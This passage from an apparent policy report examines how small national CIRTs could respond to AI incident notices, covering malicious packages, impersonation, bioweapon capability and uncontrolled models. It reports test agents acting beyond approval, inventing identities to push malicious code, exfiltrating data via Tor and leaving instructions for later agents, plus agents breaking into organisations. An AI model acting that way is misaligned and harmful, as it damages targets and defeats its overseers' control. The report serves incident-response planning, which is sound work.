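Blocking the package would have achieved very little. Anthropic says it was available for about an hour, while Hakan found that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. After that, the job was to find the machines that had run it and change every password and key it could have read. OffSeq's *mlflow-otel-instrumentor (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026) gives sensible instructions for a different package with a similar name: remove it, treat the machine as compromised, and change the machine's passwords and keys from a clean machine.

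Anthropic gave PyPI the technical details but didn't name the package in its July post, so a CIRT that read the post had nothing to search for. The security company Rescana said at the time that no signatures, domains or package names were public. In fact, the name was in OSV's database, but nobody had publicly connected it with Anthropic. Hakan says that an outside researcher made the connection in a post on 6 September, 50 days after the package appeared.

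The missing connection probably did little harm, because a team that regularly checks its computers against OSV's whole list would have found the package without knowing that an AI model had made it. But few small teams are likely to run such checks, and a notice naming the package would have let them do a single search for it by hand.

Other cases from 2026 show that the response depends heavily on the details. In May, attackers tampered with version 2.4.6 of the Python package of Mistral, a French AI developer. According to *mistralai PyPI 2.4.6 Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026), the tampered version downloaded a second program from a single IP address. An internet provider could have blocked that address with much less disruption than blocking webhook.site. The malicious code could also delete files, but only on machines in certain places, so a CIRT would have wanted to know whether its country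 was one of them.

VPNCentral's *Trojanized PyPI package hermes-px steals AI prompts* describes a package that sent users' AI requests through a hijacked endpoint tied to Université Centrale, a Tunisian university, and copied every request and answer to the attacker's database. Tunisia's national team serves the whole country, so it could have phoned the university and asked it to close the endpoint. The team could also have reported the package to PyPI, but it couldn't have removed the package itself.

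AI tools may help small teams with the analysis. In March, someone tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used AI tool. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how Callum McMahon used Anthropic's Claude to confirm the malicious code in an isolated environment and to find PyPI's security contact. An analyst with little Python experience could do the same, though someone should still check the result before the CIRT warns the country.

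### Fraud and impersonation

AI makes impersonation easier, and the target may be a single person rather than a network. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an example from a cyber test in July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

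The activity began on Saturday 25 July, and AISI's monitoring detected it on the Tuesday, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour. It later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with.

A CIRT in another country could have done much less than GitHub, which could see whom the fake accounts had contacted. Blocking Tor abroad would have been useless because the agent was working from AISI's systems. If the notice had included the account names and the malicious files, a CIRT could have warned local programmers not to open the files and checked whether anyone already had. But the maintainer had refused the code, so the project's ordinary users had nothing to remove. If he had accepted it, every country with users would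 have needed the kind of notice used for a malicious package.

Most fraud notices would probably concern bank customers or officials instead, such as when a fraudster uses a cloned voice to ask finance staff for a payment. The CIRT could publish a warning and ask a hosting company to take down a fake website. Bhutan's team already gets requests for similar help with social media. But the bank has to stop the payment, and the police have to look for the criminals. If the money has gone abroad, even the police may only be able to ask another country for help.

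A notice that criminals are using AI-generated voices would not be much use to any of them. The bank needs, within hours, the number of the account receiving the money.

### A model that can help make biological weapons

A developer may discover in testing that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, without knowing of anyone who has tried. There would be no suspect to find or network to search. The health ministry could review security at its laboratories, and the government could ask the developer what it plans to do. A low-capacity state could not test the finding itself or withdraw the model. If the developer had already published the weights, nobody could recall the copies.

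The notice is much more urgent if the developer knows that a user in the country has asked for such help. The police need the account details that night, and the health ministry needs to know which disease to look for. A small state may have to send samples abroad for testing. A CIRT can provide a duty phone, a way to confirm who sent the message, and the right phone numbers for the police and the health ministry.

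The CIRT should also keep the notice out of its ordinary systems. The ITU gives new teams incident-tracking software, and several analysts may be able to read each report in it. The notice should therefore leave out any instructions the model produced, and the CIRT should pass on the rest by phone or encrypted message, not through its general mailing list.

### A model its developer can't control

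If a model were running on hijacked servers, a CIRT could look for traffic to the addresses in the notice, ask hosting companies to search for the model's files, and get the affected machines disconnected. The large files of a copied model might be easier to find than an agent that only sends commands from a server abroad.

The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, helps explain why details matter here. It classifies AI systems by whether staff can see what the system is doing and whether they can stop or change it. If they can stop it but can't see what it is doing, they may shut down too much. If they can do neither, the system is "unmanaged", which the guide describes as the most dangerous state. The guide is for organisations that deploy AI systems themselves. A low-capacity state dealing with a foreign model would usually start in the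 unmanaged category and would depend on the developer to get out of it.

Suppose a CIRT learns only that a model is using servers at a local hosting company. It could ask the company to disconnect everything, but that might take a hospital's booking system offline. With the address of one server, the company could disconnect only that server and keep the hospital's system online.

The team would also need to know whether to disconnect the machine immediately or watch it for a while, and how to preserve evidence. A guidebook from In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, covers both points. It warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it. The developer could put the relevant part of that plan in the notice.

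Disconnecting the original agent may not be enough. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A notice should therefore list any accounts and files the agent left behind, including those on services that seem unrelated to the attack.

### Do CIRTs have any AI duties or training?

There is no clear public example of a national CIRT that has a legal duty to handle AI incidents specifically, or a named contact for them. Most probably rely on their general duty to deal with computer incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that organisations under the European Union's cybersecurity rules may already have to report AI-related incidents that affect essential services. That duty depends on what was disrupted, so it wouldn't normally cover an incident in which a chatbot helped a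 would-be poisoner.

AI guidance for response teams is growing quickly, but much of it is still in draft. In the United States, the government has asked NIST, the national standards agency, to bring AI into its incident response standards. According to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), NIST plans to update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems, such as model theft or poisoned training data. It also plans to produce recommendations for harm caused by misuse or malfunction, including AI help with biological weapons. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon were still asking whether existing guidance was sufficient.

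NIST first published its general guide to incident response in 2004 and released the third revision in 2025. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, considers how to adapt it for AI incidents. He notes that AI can be the target of an incident or can deceive people, for instance by writing better phishing messages. In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of further advice, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, has released its own framework for responding to incidents in AI systems.

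Japan's guide lists computer incident response teams among its intended readers. It says existing guides are not tailored to AI, but that the usual stages of incident response still apply: preparing, detecting and analysing, containing and recovering, and learning lessons afterwards. Small teams would therefore not have to start from scratch.

Most of this advice is for organisations that use AI systems or defend them. A CIRT in Malawi needs something simpler, such as a page on what to do when a company abroad reports that its model has caused trouble in Malawi. FIRST doesn't seem to have published such a procedure. CERT-In's April 2026 advisory helps organisations prepare for AI-assisted attacks, but it doesn't cover whom a CIRT's own analysts should call about a biological threat.

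### A notice on a Friday evening

In this hypothetical case, a national team has five staff, one of whom is on call. A foreign developer reports that its AI agent has published a package that steals passwords. The table shows what might happen if the notice includes the package's name, its file signatures and the address it sends data to, and what might happen if the notice is only a general warning.

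| Time | Notice with details | General warning |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 18:10 | The analyst's duty phone rings | The analyst's duty phone rings |
| 18:25 | She calls the sender back on a known number and acknowledges the notice | She does the same, but the sender can't name the package yet |
| 19:00 | She searches government web logs for the address and finds two machines, one at the statistics office and one at the tax office | She looks through public lists of malicious packages and can't tell which one it is |
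| 19:30 | The statistics office disconnects its machine, but nobody answers at the tax office | She phones her manager, and they discuss whether to warn everybody |
| 20:30 | She reaches the tax office through the ministry's duty officer, and it turns out that a programmer had used the same web service for a test | She asks the organisations on her list to keep their logs and not to shut anything down |
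| 21:30 | She sends the details and instructions to banks, hospitals, telecoms companies and universities | Two banks call to ask what they should look for, and she can't tell them |
| 23:00 | The statistics office has changed the stolen passwords from a clean computer | She asks the sender for an update in the morning and goes to bed |
| Saturday, 10:00 | She phones those who haven't replied, and a university finds a third machine | The sender names the package, and she starts her search |

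The general warning has used up 15 hours, which is plenty of time for an intruder to use stolen passwords. It still had some value, because many systems overwrite their logs after a few weeks, and asking people to keep them can save evidence they would need later. An organisation that kept its logs for only 30 days could not have checked them for mlflow-ui when the link to Anthropic became public after 50 days.

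The analyst in the example has a duty phone, access to the government's logs and someone to call at the ministry. Many real analysts would lack at least one of these. Without the logs, she could do little before 21:30 except prepare her message to the other organisations. If she had no duty phone, she might not see the notice until 08:10 on Monday, 62 hours after it arrived.

When a notice has no technical details, the most useful thing the CIRT can do is ask the developer for just one: a package name, an address, or the country where the affected machines are. The developer may have left it out by mistake, or because its lawyers were still reviewing a longer text.

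### False alarms and notices nobody can use

Even an accurate notice can waste responders' time. Only 15 systems ran Anthropic's package. If each of the 143 national CIRTs had spent four hours looking for them, the search would have taken 572 hours, or more than 14 working weeks for one person, and most teams would have found nothing. The package sent its stolen data to a site that presumably recorded where each upload came from, so Anthropic could probably have narrowed the search to a few countries. A relay should limit its notices to the affected countries whenever it can identify them.

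Searches also produce false alarms. Suppose a government has 5,000 computers and two have run the package. If one in 500 of the others has contacted webhook.site for ordinary reasons, a search for that address will flag about 12 machines, ten of which never ran the package. Checking all 12 takes six hours at half an hour each. A second search for the exact package name might rule out most of the false alarms in minutes.

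Training slides from Black Hills Information Security (2026) list two further problems for response teams: AI incidents have no concrete definition, and hype makes it hard to tell which reports matter. If a relay forwarded every alarming story about AI, analysts would learn to ignore the relay and might then miss a notice that concerned their own country.

The damage from a false alarm varies widely. If a bank changes some passwords unnecessarily, it loses an hour or two. If a government disconnects its main hosting company because of a rumour about a runaway model, people may be unable to collect benefits or book a doctor's appointment. A false biological warning could lead people to avoid hospitals when they need care.

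A CIRT should therefore require less certainty for steps that are easy and reversible. It could reasonably ask companies to keep their logs after an unconfirmed warning, but it should want an address and a second source before asking anyone to disconnect a hospital. A notice that arrives at the weekend can wait until Monday if nobody in the country could act on it sooner.

### Do CIRTs fit, or do other offices matter more?

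Past incidents support sending AI incident notices to CIRTs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, Anthropic's models broke into companies, and AISI's agents tried to plant malicious code. In each case, the victim or target needed the kind of help that CIRTs already give. Such incidents should become more common, because more agents will probably get internet access and passwords. CIRTs also get practice from ordinary attacks, while an office that handled only AI incidents might sit idle for months.

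However, these cases are a skewed sample, because developers have looked hardest for break-ins. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what its models did), first filtering them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It found no further incidents as serious as the four it knew about. The filter works well for finding an agent attacking a company, but it is a poor way to find a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

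Raunak and Cihon's examples are more varied, including false answers, encouragement of delusions or self-harm, failures in critical infrastructure, and help with a biological weapon. A CIRT could help with perhaps one or two of these. Health services and the police would also have to deal with the consequences if the warning arrived too late, so it makes little sense to wait for a CIRT analyst to think of alerting them.

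Their categories describe causes, so they are awkward for deciding whom to call. An agent's break-in and a chatbot's help with a weapon would both seem to count as misuse or malfunction, but the first requires changing stolen passwords and the second requires a police investigation. A relay should sort notices by what needs to be done next. If that involves a computer network, the notice should go to the CIRT first. If it involves a person or a disease, the notice should go to the police or the health ministry at the same time as the CIRT, because waiting for the CIRT to forward it would add a step that can fail.

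The cyber view is probably right about most of the notices that would arrive in the next few years, but wrong about some of the worst ones. An incident may also become more than a cyber problem after the first call. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network causes a cyber incident, but if it has altered patients' records, doctors need to know before the next round of medication. The CIRT can disconnect the server, but someone at the health ministry has to tell the wards to switch to paper records.
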